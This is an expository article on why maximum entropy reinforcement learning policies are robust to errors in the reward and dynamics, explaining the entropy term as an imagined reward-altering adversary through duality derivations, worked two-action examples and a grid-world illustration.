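# Robustness of maximum entropy policies to errors in the reward and the dynamics

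## The maximum entropy objective and what robustness means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions. Several widely used algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), use this bonus, and their users have often reported that the learned behaviour still works well when conditions change. A family of theorems now explains part of this observation by showing that training with the bonus also prepares the program for an imagined opponent who tampers with the reward and, under further conditions, for one who tampers with how the world responds to actions.

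### States, actions and return

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out, the process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, transition probabilities P and a distribution over starting states. At each step the program observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward, here written r(s,a), and P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s'. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle these probabilities, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The expected return of the policy is

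J(π; P, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average runs over everything that may happen when π acts under P, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm with seven joints to push a puck to a randomly chosen spot on a table. The state consists of 52 numbers that give the positions and velocities of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the puck's position, orientation and velocities. An action sets a target angle for each joint. The reward is 0 at every step at which the puck is within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 at every other step, so a high return requires getting the puck there quickly and keeping it there. The nominal dynamics are the transitions produced by the physics simulator used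 in training. On the real table, the transitions depend instead on the real friction, latency and mass of the puck.

If the program can see the whole state, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest possible expected return, so using a random policy needs a justification. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that ordinary reinforcement learning can be derived from the axioms of utility theory, but the maximum entropy version has no such foundation.

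### The entropy term and the policy it produces

The entropy of a policy in state s measures how spread out its choices are:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log n, when the policy chooses uniformly among n actions. The maximum entropy objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step, with weight 1/β:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + (1/β) H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

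The weight 1/β is the temperature. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the bonus applies to future states as well as the present one. A state from which many actions lead to good results is therefore worth more than a state from which only one does, and the policy steers towards it. Merely adding noise to each decision would not create this preference.

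A slightly more general objective penalizes departure from a reference policy π0. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. The reference can carry prior knowledge. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, give the example of a reference that assigns a low probability to walking into a wall, an action that is usually but not always a mistake. If π0 is uniform over n actions, every π0(a|s) equals 1/n, and the formula collapses to log n − H. Hence

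(1/β) H = (1/β) log n − (1/β) KL(π‖π0).

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ by (1/β) log n per step. If every state has the same n actions and the policy cannot make an episode end early, the total difference is the same for every policy, so both objectives have the same best policy.

What does that policy look like? Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive it first for a single decision. Write Z for Σₐ π0(a) exp(βr(a)) and define a candidate policy π⋆(a) = π0(a) exp(βr(a)) / Z. Taking logarithms of the candidate and substituting them into KL(π‖π⋆) gives, after rearrangement,

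E[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π⋆).

The left side is the regularized value, which we want to maximize. On the right side, only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π⋆. Therefore π⋆ is the unique best policy, and its regularized value is (1/β) log Z.

For a sequence of decisions the immediate reward gives way to a value that looks ahead. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted regularized value of whatever state comes next, and let V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)). These two definitions refer to each other, and repeated substitution converges to a solution. The optimal policy is then

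π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( β(Q(s,a) − V(s)) ),

or, without the normalizing term, π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)). Each action keeps its reference probability, scaled up or down exponentially according to its worth. At a very high temperature (β near 0) the policy stays at the reference; as the temperature falls towards zero it approaches the deterministic policy that always takes the best action.

In a single decision between two actions with rewards 2 and 1, a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy picks the better action with probability 0.73 and earns 1.73 on average. With β = 10 it picks the better action almost always, and with β = 0.1 it does so with probability of only about 0.525. At β = 1 the regularized value is 1.62 with the KL penalty subtracted and 2.31 with the entropy bonus added, and the second figure is more than any policy can earn in this problem. The two values differ by log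 2, the constant from before. This constant does not affect the choice of policy, but it matters a great deal for a guarantee about the size of the return. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) traces several puzzling conclusions in earlier work to this constant, which appears again in the theorem on rewards.

### Robustness as a game against an adversary

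In the theorems, robustness has an exact meaning. The designer picks a policy; an adversary, who has seen the policy, then picks the reward and the dynamics under which it will run, from a set fixed in advance. The designer wants the policy whose worst outcome is best:

max over π of [ min over (r', P') in the set of J(π; P', r') ].

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, use this definition for both kinds of change. When only the dynamics vary, the problem is usually called a robust Markov decision process and the set of allowed transition functions the uncertainty set, as in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The adversary need not exist, since its purpose is to establish a guarantee for the whole set. If a policy earns at least some amount against the worst member, it earns at least that amount against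 every member. That amount is the certified floor, the set for which it holds is the robust set, and a budget ε usually limits how far the adversary may depart from the training problem. A larger budget can lower the worst-case return of a given policy but never raise it, so the size of the set and the height of the floor are informative only when given together.

Engineers also use the word "robust" for other properties. Domain randomization, the method that Peng and colleagues applied to the puck, draws new simulator parameters for every training episode and maximizes the *average* return over the draws. A policy that scores 10 in nine simulators and 0 in a tenth has a higher average than one that scores 6 in all ten (9 versus 6), but a lower worst case (0 versus 6). "Robust" can also mean that a policy keeps satisfying constraints. A robot may have to keep its joints within limits regardless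 of the effect on its reward, and *SPiDR* (2025) describes a method for keeping such limits when a policy moves from simulator to hardware. Either of the two policies above could violate such limits, whatever its return. All three aims are still in use. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, implements a method that trains against an adversary pushing the robot with bounded forces, alongside domain randomization and a group of "robust safe methods" that includes SPiDR. The theorems on maximum entropy policies concern the worst-case return. They guarantee only that the average is at least the worst-case bound, and they guarantee nothing about constraints unless the reward encodes them.

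### A wrong reward and a wrong simulator

The adversary's two moves correspond to two ordinary mistakes, one about the reward and one about the dynamics. The puck experiment is an example of the second. Peng and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator with fixed parameters and little calibration, and it succeeded in none of 10 trials on the real arm. A policy of the same design trained with randomized parameters succeeded in about two thirds of 12 trials. The target and the scoring were the same on the real table as in the simulator, but the arm and the puck moved differently.

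The reward would be wrong if a glass also stood on the table and the designers didn't want it knocked over. Here r depends only on the puck, so it is a proxy for a reward r' that subtracts, say, 10 whenever the arm knocks the glass over. The error Δ = r − r' is then 10 for those actions and 0 for all others. Even if the simulator is perfect, a policy that knocks the glass over on the shortest path to the target still receives the full reward under r. Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper lists less contrived sources of such errors: designers who are unsure what the right reward is, users whose wishes vary between occasions, and facts that the program cannot observe, such as the true cause of a patient's illness.

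The two mistakes also behave differently in the mathematics. If only the reward is wrong, the policy visits the same states with the same probabilities as in training, and

J(π; P, r') = J(π; P, r) − E[ Σₜ γᵗ Δ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The loss from an error in the reward is the expected discounted sum of that error along the trajectory. In the example, it is 10 times the expected discounted number of knocked-over glasses. The effects of a change in the dynamics can't be added up this way, because changing one transition changes the probabilities of all the states that follow, including states the program rarely visited in training. This is one reason to expect a cleaner theorem for rewards than for dynamics.

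### Why random policies looked safer

People expected randomness to make behavior more robust before there were proofs. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who always chooses rock, but not one who chooses evenly at random among the three. Haarnoja and colleagues argued that, for robots, ordinary training finds the best way to do a task, while maximum entropy training is meant to find all the ways, so the program has more options when something disturbs one of them. In the puck example, the program would learn many routes to the target, some of which may remain open after somebody puts an obstacle on the table.

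Whether randomizing helps depends on what the adversary may do. Suppose there are two routes and the adversary can block only one. If the policy is deterministic, the adversary blocks the route it uses, and the puck never arrives. If the policy chooses each route half the time, the adversary can stop only half of the attempts. But if the adversary can decide about each route separately, it can block both, and the mixture is worth no more than the deterministic policy. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) restates the general result that randomizing never improves the best worst-case return when the adversary chooses the transitions independently for every pair of state and action, but can improve it when the choices for different actions in one state depend on each other. The entropy term puts a similar constraint on changes to the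 reward, so the adversary has to trade off changes to one action's reward against changes to another's.

Randomness can also hurt performance when the reward and dynamics are unchanged. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a small example in which half of the available actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, actions within a narrow band, one tenth of the action range, earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state every action earns −1. The best policy enters the good state and acts precisely, but acting precisely allows very little entropy. At temperature 1, with the entropy bonus included, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad state, where acting randomly does not reduce the reward, about −0.3. The maximum entropy policy therefore favours the bad state. SAC did so in the experiment,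 while PPO, a common algorithm used as the comparison without maximum entropy training, learned to choose the actions that lead to the good state. This result is consistent with a worst-case guarantee, which can hold even for a policy that performs poorly on the task it was trained on.

Many papers train a stochastic policy but, as Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019, evaluate it with the randomness switched off. A lower bound proved for the stochastic policy does not automatically hold for the deterministic one.

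The intuition about many routes does not specify which changes to the reward and dynamics a given maximum entropy policy is robust to, how the temperature limits the changes an adversary can make, or what return is guaranteed under the worst of those changes. A theorem that answers all three questions may still be of little use if the robust set excludes the errors designers actually make, or if the guaranteed return is lower than what a robot arm would get by staying still.

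## How the entropy term acts as an adversary who changes the reward

For any policy, the penalty (1/β) KL(π‖π0) equals the most reward an adversary could take from that policy by changing the reward function, subject to one inequality in each state. Maximizing the regularized value is therefore equivalent to maximizing the worst-case return under these changes. The proof uses only elementary calculus, and its idea comes from a forecasting problem.

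### The forecasting game behind the theorem

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability q(x) to each possible outcome x of some event and then pays −log q(x) for the outcome that occurs. This charge, the log-loss, is small if the forecaster thought the outcome likely, and it grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities p(x), the average charge is

−Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

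The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the forecaster does best by announcing the true probabilities. Even then, the forecaster's expected loss is the entropy H(p).

If an opponent can choose any distribution p over n outcomes, the opponent maximizes the entropy by making all outcomes equally likely. A forecaster who assigns 1/n to every outcome has a log-loss of log n whatever happens. Any other forecast gives some outcome a probability below 1/n, and has a larger loss if that outcome occurs. With two outcomes, a forecast of 90% and 10% has a loss of 2.30 when the outcome given 10% occurs, while an even forecast always has a loss of 0.69. According to Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper, Grünwald and Dawid showed in 2004 that, in general, choosing the distribution with the most entropy is the same problem as minimizing the worst-case log-loss.

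The result also holds for conditional distributions, of which a policy is one. The outcome to forecast is then the action that the agent (the program following the policy) takes next:

H(π(·|s)) = min over q of E[ −log q(a|s) ].

An entropy bonus is equivalent to an extra reward of −log q(a|s), where a predictor who knows the policy chooses q to make that reward as small as possible. An agent whose actions are predictable therefore receives little extra reward.

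### A single decision with rewards

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, expressed the KL penalty as a game of this kind. They started from a theory of decision-making with limited resources, in which an agent begins with a prior policy π0 and moving to a different policy π takes information-processing effort equal to (1/β) KL(π‖π0). The agent maximizes its expected reward minus this effort. This quantity, called the "free energy" after its counterpart in physics, is identical to the regularized value.

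Ortega and Lee showed that an agent without the KL penalty would choose the same policy if it faced an imaginary adversary. The agent commits to π, then the adversary subtracts an amount from the reward of each action and incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with these amounts. The method also applies to other penalties. If the agent's objective contains no penalty, the corresponding adversary can't change the reward. In modern portfolio theory, where an investor subtracts a risk term that is quadratic in the holdings, the adversary's penalty is quadratic too.

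Their analysis covers one decision. In principle this includes sequential problems, because one can treat the choice of an entire policy as a single move at the start, as game theorists do. But doing so hides the states and transitions, so the analysis can't show where in a task the adversary would change the reward.

### From a penalty to a limit on the errors

The derivation is simplest for one state, with s left out of the notation. For a fixed policy π, let the adversary choose a number Δ(a) for each action, so that the agent receives r'(a) = r(a) − Δ(a). Define

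G(Δ) = Σₐ π(a)Δ(a) − (1/β) [ Σₐ π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) − 1 ].

The first sum is the agent's average loss, and the term with the bracket is the price that the adversary pays. When the adversary raises Δ(a) slightly, the loss grows at the rate π(a) and the price at the rate π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)). The loss grows faster while Δ(a) is low and the price grows faster once it is high, so G reaches its maximum where the two rates are equal. Solving for the alteration gives

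Δ⋆(a) = (1/β) log( π(a) / π0(a) ).

At Δ⋆ the terms π0(a) exp(βΔ⋆(a)) are just the probabilities π(a), which sum to 1. The bracket vanishes, and the remaining sum is the KL penalty. Hence

(1/β) KL(π‖π0) = max over Δ of G(Δ).

This is an example of convex duality, the principle that a convex function equals, at each point, the highest of the straight lines (or planes) that lie below it. For each fixed Δ, G is linear in π and never exceeds the penalty. It equals the penalty only if the numbers π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) sum to 1, and then only at the policy that has these numbers as its probabilities. Ortega and Lee's version of Δ⋆ has an extra constant, −(log β)/β, because they scale the term that limits the adversary differently. The constant is the same for all actions and is zero when β = 1.

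Subtracting both sides from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

Σₐ π(a)r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) = min over Δ of { Σₐ π(a)[r(a) − Δ(a)] + (1/β) [ Σₐ π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) − 1 ] }.

An agent that maximizes the left side over π solves a max-min problem. The agent chooses π, and the adversary then chooses Δ to minimize the sum of the agent's altered reward and the adversary's penalty.

A price is not yet a robust set, because it discourages large alterations without forbidding any. To get a set, suppose that the alteration satisfies

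Σₐ π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

The bracket is then zero or negative, so the altered reward alone is at least as large as the whole expression in braces. The minimum of that expression is the regularized value, so every Δ that satisfies the inequality leaves the agent with at least the regularized value. This is the highest possible lower bound for the set, because Δ⋆ satisfies the inequality with equality and brings the agent's return down to the regularized value. An adversary constrained by the inequality can therefore do exactly as much damage as one who is penalized instead. Brekelmans and colleagues prove this equivalence for a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence.

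The inequality contains π0 and β but not π, so a designer can write down the robust set before training starts, as the definition of a robust problem requires. Only the worst member of the set depends on the policy.

The unchanged reward (Δ = 0) satisfies the inequality with equality, because the reference probabilities sum to 1. If the adversary lowers the reward of one action, it must raise the reward of another action in the same state. Because the exponential curves upward, the increases must outweigh the cuts when both are averaged over the reference policy. This rules out errors like the one with the forgotten glass on the robot's table, where the training reward for knocking the glass over is 10 too high and no opposite error offsets it. That error violates the inequality at every temperature, so a floor that covers it must be lower than the regularized value.

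The forecaster from the log-loss game reappears in this set. When the inequality holds with equality, the numbers q(a) = π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) are positive and sum to 1. Choosing an alteration thus amounts to choosing a forecast of the agent's action, and the agent's average loss is

Σₐ π(a)Δ(a) = (1/β) [ KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖q) ].

The adversary lowers the agent's expected reward the most when it predicts the agent's action probabilities exactly, q = π. Any other q leaves the expected reward (1/β) KL(π‖q) above this minimum.

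### Two actions, worked through

Take again the decision between two actions with rewards 2 and 1, a uniform reference and β = 1. The maximum entropy policy chooses the better action with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. The worst alteration is

Δ⋆ = ( log(0.73/0.5), log(0.27/0.5) ) = (0.38, −0.62).

The adversary changes the rewards by −0.38 and +0.62, so both actions now give a reward of 1.62. The constraint holds with equality, since 0.5 × 1.46 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 1. The agent's average reward is therefore 1.62, which matches the earlier regularized value and is the certified lower bound. The same policy averages 1.73 under the original rewards, so the worst change in the set lowers its average reward by 0.11.

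Milder changes within the set reduce the policy's earnings less. If the adversary lowers the better reward to 1.5, it has to raise the other to at least 2.05, and the policy earns 1.65. If it could lower the better reward to 1.5 and leave the other at 1, the policy would earn 1.37, well below the floor. That change is outside the set because the sum in the constraint comes to 1.32.

Other policies have lower floors against the same set of alterations:

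| Probability of the better action | Its reward after the worst alteration | The other action's reward | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | raised without limit | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 2.61 | 1.53 |
| 0.73 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

Ordinary training would produce the policy in the first row. The adversary can offer an enormous reward for the action that this agent never takes, since the agent will never collect it, and use nearly all of its allowance to lower the reward for the action that the agent always takes. At 0.9 the agent is still too predictable. The adversary's reply makes the neglected action worth almost twice as much as the favoured one, so the agent would have gained by choosing it more often. At 0.5 the adversary can do no damage, but the agent gives up too much reward to achieve this.

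The two actions have equal altered rewards only at 0.73. The agent is then indifferent between them, which is characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player does equally well with any choice against an opponent who chooses evenly at random. Any policy earns 1.62 against the fixed rewards (1.62, 1.62), but the agent's probabilities still matter because the adversary would have a more damaging reply to any other policy, as the other rows of the table show.

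Ortega and Lee prove that the agent must be indifferent among all actions. The order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference in this game, so we can let the adversary move first. The agent would then face fixed rewards and use only the actions with the highest reward. If it left an action unused, the adversary's best reply would be to add an unlimited bonus to that action. This would make the action the best one available, contradicting the assumption that the agent had a reason to avoid it.

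### Long sequences of decisions

For a sequence of decisions the constraint applies in every state:

Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(βΔ(s,a)) ≤ 1.

As before, the total loss is the discounted sum of the errors along the way. In each state visited, the average error is at most the KL penalty for that state. Adding these bounds over time gives

J(π; P, r − Δ) ≥ J(π; P, r) − (1/β) E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ].

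The right side is the regularized value of π. The bound holds for every policy, whether or not training has finished, and it is an equality when the alteration is Δ⋆(s,a) = (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)). If maximum entropy training succeeds, it finds the policy with the highest lower bound.

For that optimal policy the worst alteration has a simple meaning. The policy has the form π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), so taking logarithms gives

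Δ⋆(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much its value exceeds the value of the state. The adversary subtracts this advantage from the action's reward, which lowers the reward of good actions and raises the reward of bad ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantages in a state average to zero under the policy. Here V already has the penalty subtracted, so the average advantage is (1/β) KL(π‖π0), which is the amount the adversary takes on average in that state.

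The indifference also becomes stronger. By the definition of Q, the altered reward is

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) − Q(s,a) + V(s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s,a].

Along any trajectory, these rewards nearly all cancel because the value subtracted at one step is added back at the next. On average, only V(s₀), the value of the starting state, remains. Every policy therefore earns the same average return under the worst-case reward, however badly it would do at the original task. In the puck example, leaving the puck alone would earn as much as pushing it to the target.

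Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, found this form of the reward while solving a much more general problem. They describe a policy by its visits, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair, and allow the designer to maximize any concave function of the visits. One such function is expected reward minus a KL penalty. Others cover imitation learning, which has no reward function and tries to match an expert's visits, and exploration for its own sake, which maximizes the entropy of the visits.

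For all of these objectives, Husain and colleagues prove that the best achievable value equals the minimum, over rewards r', of the highest return that any policy could earn under r' plus a penalty for choosing r'. The adversary moves first here, and a minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves does not affect the value. For the objective of soft actor-critic, the penalty is the same exponential expression as before with a uniform reference, evaluated in the state where it is largest. An adversary that alters the rewards heavily in a single state therefore incurs the full penalty for that state, even if it leaves most of the task untouched.

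Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy maximizes ordinary expected return under the worst-case reward. They find this striking because it connects regularized training with utility theory, where the entropy bonus otherwise has no foundation. With a KL penalty the connection is weak, because the cancelling sum shows that every policy is optimal under that reward. The maximum entropy policy differs from the others in its floor when the adversary can see the policy and respond.

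### The plain entropy bonus

Eysenbach and Levine proved their 2019 theorem for the plain entropy bonus, without a reference policy and with β = 1. It follows from the forecasting game in one step. Replacing the entropy by the predictor's smallest possible log-loss turns the maximum entropy objective into a worst-case return over the rewards

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) − log q(a|s),

where q may be any policy. The worst choice of q is again the agent's own policy.

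In the two-action example, the adversary now adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the first reward and −log 0.27 = 1.31 to the second, so both become 2.31. The agent is still indifferent between the actions, but the adversary has raised both rewards. It can't lower either one, because a probability q is at most 1 and −log q is never negative. The original rewards are also outside the adversary's set, because without the reference probabilities the constraint is Σₐ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ 1, and an unaltered reward gives a sum of 2. Under the original rewards, the policy's expected reward is 1.73, which is less than 2.31. The theorem is still correct, but a designer would be wrong to treat 2.31 as a guarantee for rewards close to (2, 1).

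Brekelmans and colleagues resolved the puzzle by restoring the reference policy. With n actions in every state, the rewards covered by the entropy version are those covered by the KL version plus (1/β) log n at each step, and the floor rises by the same constant. The two theorems therefore give the same guarantee, measured from different zero points. The KL version is preferable because its set contains the training reward as well as rewards that are lower for some actions.

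When actions are continuous, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, the policy is a probability density. A density can exceed 1, so the adversary can sometimes lower rewards after all. But a density also depends on the units, which is a further defect of the plain entropy version. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians divides the density by 57.3 and raises the apparent floor by 4.05/β per step for each joint, though the robot's behaviour is unchanged. The KL divergence from a reference policy does not depend on the units, because changing them scales both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

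Eysenbach and Levine tested the 2019 theorem on problems with five actions whose average rewards they drew at random. The learner received only a noisy reward for the action it chose. They compared maximum entropy learning with fictitious play, an older method for games that alternates between finding the best policy against past rewards and the worst reward against past policies. On ten such problems, maximum entropy learning converged to the best possible worst-case reward and fictitious play did not. A variant of fictitious play that also received the rewards of actions it had not chosen did about as well as maximum entropy learning. The result confirms that maximum entropy learning solves the game without training an opponent. It can't show that the game resembles real errors in a reward, because the researchers took the worst-case rewards from the theorem's set, where the worst-case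 return equals the maximum entropy objective.

In their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine replaced the family r − log q with an explicit limit, which requires

E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp( r(sₜ,a) − r'(sₜ,a) ) ] ≤ ε,

with an integral in place of the inner sum when actions are continuous. The limit applies to the average over a whole trajectory, so the adversary can save its budget in some states and spend it in others. This makes the set larger, but also dependent on the policy, since the policy determines which states count in the average. The theorem states that the worst-case return equals the maximum entropy objective for some positive ε. A direct calculation puts the equality at ε = 0: the worst-case reward r − log π already makes the left side zero, and every further unit of budget lowers the worst-case return by one unit. Eysenbach and Levine describe the reward theorem as a simple extension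 of earlier work, and they needed it mainly as a step towards their result on changed dynamics.

### The adversary in a grid world

Brekelmans and colleagues also extended the analysis from the KL divergence to the α-divergences, a family of penalties with a parameter α that includes the KL divergence at α = 1. With some of these penalties, the optimal policy gives zero probability to some actions that the reference policy allows, which never happens with a KL penalty. Indifference can then fail, as it does in a choice between rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 with α = 3 and β = 10. The optimal policy always takes the better action, and the two actions have different worst-case rewards. Regularization alone therefore does not guarantee full indifference, which depends on the shape of the penalty.

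For the KL penalty, indifference provides a practical test of whether training has finished. At the optimum,

r(s,a) + γ E[V(s') | s,a] − (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) = V(s)

for every action in every state. Earlier researchers had derived this equation, under the name path consistency, and built training methods that reduce the gap between its two sides. Brekelmans and colleagues recognized it as the statement that the adversary has made all actions equally good. If the left side differs between two actions, the policy is not yet optimal.

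They used the test in a small grid world, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. It receives +5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping into water and 0 for any other move. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a uniform reference, they trained policies at three temperatures and confirmed with the path consistency equation that each was optimal. They trained the policies without an adversary, then calculated the worst change to the rewards from the action probabilities. They drew this change on the map, with one colour for lowered rewards and another for raised ones.

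In the square immediately to the left of the goal, the obvious move is to the right. At the two higher temperatures, the adversary lowers the reward for that move and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water. These changes follow from the formula because the move to the right has a probability far above its reference value of one quarter, while the detours have probabilities below one quarter. A policy that occasionally steps towards the water hedges against this adversary, because the detour might earn more reward than the designer expected, even though such steps look careless under the original reward.

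At the lowest temperature, the policy is nearly deterministic and can withstand only small changes to the reward. At the highest temperature, it can withstand much larger changes, but its regularized value is lower, so the certified floor is lower too.

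## How large the set of covered reward errors is

In the grid world, policies trained at higher temperatures could withstand larger changes to the reward. The earlier paper by Eysenbach and Levine contains one argument for this conclusion and one against it.

### Does a higher temperature cover more errors?

Eysenbach and Levine show in their main text that, for changes to the dynamics, the adversary's budget is at least as large as the entropy of the policy. They advise raising the temperature to get a larger robust set. In an appendix, they are surprised to find the opposite effect for changes to the reward. For a fixed training reward, the robust set at a higher temperature is a strict subset of the set at a lower one.

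For the plain entropy bonus, their reward set consists of the alterations with Σₐ exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1. In the earlier example with two actions and training rewards of 2 and 1, an adversary that changes both rewards by the same amount must raise each by at least (log 2)/β to satisfy the inequality. This minimum is 0.69 at β = 1 and 6.93 at β = 0.1, so raising both rewards by 1 is in the set at β = 1 but not at the higher temperature, β = 0.1. The set shrinks as the temperature rises because it moves upwards, away from the training reward. The floor also rises, from 2.31 to 8.44, but a floor of 8.44 for rewards around (9, 8) gives no useful information about a task whose rewards are 2 and 1.

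Restoring the reference policy, as Brekelmans and colleagues did, lowers every reward in the set by (1/β) log n, where n is the number of actions, and so removes this drift. The training reward then belongs to the set at every temperature, and the order of the sets reverses. The reason is a general property of exponential averages: the quantity

(1/β) log Σₐ π0(a) exp(βΔ(a))

never increases when β falls, because a smaller β gives less weight to the largest errors. An alteration that satisfies the constraint at one temperature therefore satisfies it at every higher temperature.

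For the two actions, with a uniform reference, the numbers are as follows.

| β | Certified floor | Limit on the cut to one reward | Rise in the other reward that offsets a cut of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.07 | no rise is enough |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 6.93 | 0.53 |

As the temperature rises, the floor approaches 1.5, which is what a policy earns by choosing at random.

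Eysenbach and Levine had come close to this answer when they asked which other rewards the robust set can include if it has to include some particular reward r'. In their plot, the sets are larger at higher temperatures, and Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this plot matches the one for the KL penalty. The sets in the two papers therefore have the same shape and differ only in where they are placed. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that covering more rewards is not always desirable, since a policy that has to be robust to everything may have to do nothing, and this warning applies to both versions.

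### A smaller set with the same floor

The floor alone doesn't determine the set. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, attach a much smaller set to the same penalty. ("MDP" is short for Markov decision process.) Their adversary changes the reward of each action separately, subject to

Δ(s,a) ≤ (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ).

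The right side is the worst-case alteration Δ⋆ from the duality argument. For the policy that picks the better action with probability 0.73, the condition is that both altered rewards are at least 1.62, so the policy earns at least 1.62.

Every member of this smaller set also satisfies the exponential constraint, because rearranging the set's condition gives π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ π(a), and summing over the actions gives the constraint. The converse is false. The reward (1.5, 2.05) satisfies the exponential constraint but lies outside the smaller set, because 1.5 is below 1.62. The same is true of the training reward (2, 1), because 1 is below 1.62. The smaller set contains the training reward only if the policy equals the reference, since a policy that gives one action more probability than the reference does must give another action less.

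For one fixed policy, however, the exponential set is smaller than it could be. The 0.73 policy earns the average of the rewards weighted by its action probabilities, so the rewards under which it earns at least 1.62 fill a half-plane. The exponential set covers only part of that half-plane. Its advantage is that it works for all policies at once, since it contains exactly those alterations under which every policy still earns at least its own regularized value.

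When the set of reward errors is fixed in advance and the adversary treats each action separately, some deterministic policy is always among the best. Derman and colleagues explain that the maximum entropy policy is still random because their set changes with the policy.

They mainly work in the other direction, from a chosen set of errors to the penalty that protects against it. Suppose the list of reward errors in each state has a Euclidean length of at most ρ. The matching penalty is ρ times the Euclidean length of the list of action probabilities. With ρ = 0.5, this set includes a cut of 0.5 to the better of the two rewards with no rise in the other, which the entropy set excludes at every temperature. The best policy for this set always takes the better action and guarantees a reward of at least 1.5. Randomizing helps only when ρ exceeds 1, the gap between the two rewards, so a random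 policy is the wrong protection if a designer expects small errors that nothing offsets.

A designer can also keep the entropy bonus and change the training reward. In another appendix, Eysenbach and Levine take a list of rewards that the policy has to handle and search for a training reward whose robust set includes them all. They tested this on ten problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn reward functions. The method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random and 56% for training on the lowest of the five rewards for each action. The search needs the complete reward functions, so it suits a designer who can write down the candidates but can't choose between them.

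### What a budget costs

The worst-case return equals the maximum entropy objective only when the budget ε is 0, although Eysenbach and Levine's theorem on rewards states that they are equal for some positive ε. For a single decision at β = 1, the theorem's constraint becomes log Σₐ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε.

In the two-action example, the worst rewards are (2.31, 2.31) when ε = 0. With a larger budget of ε = 0.5, the adversary can lower them to (1.81, 1.81), because subtracting 0.5 from every reward raises the left side of the constraint by exactly 0.5. It can't lower the return further, because adding 0.5 back to every reward turns any alteration allowed with ε = 0.5 into one allowed with ε = 0. The same argument works for every ε, so the worst-case return is 2.31 − ε.

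The slip is in the step of the proof that replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty. The penalty should apply to the amount by which the adversary exceeds ε, but Eysenbach and Levine apply it to the whole amount, which drops the term −ε. The omission is easy to miss because the same adversary is optimal in both versions.

A budget of log 2 = 0.69 lowers the floor from 2.31 to 1.62. The resulting set is exactly the one for a uniform reference, and it includes the training reward.

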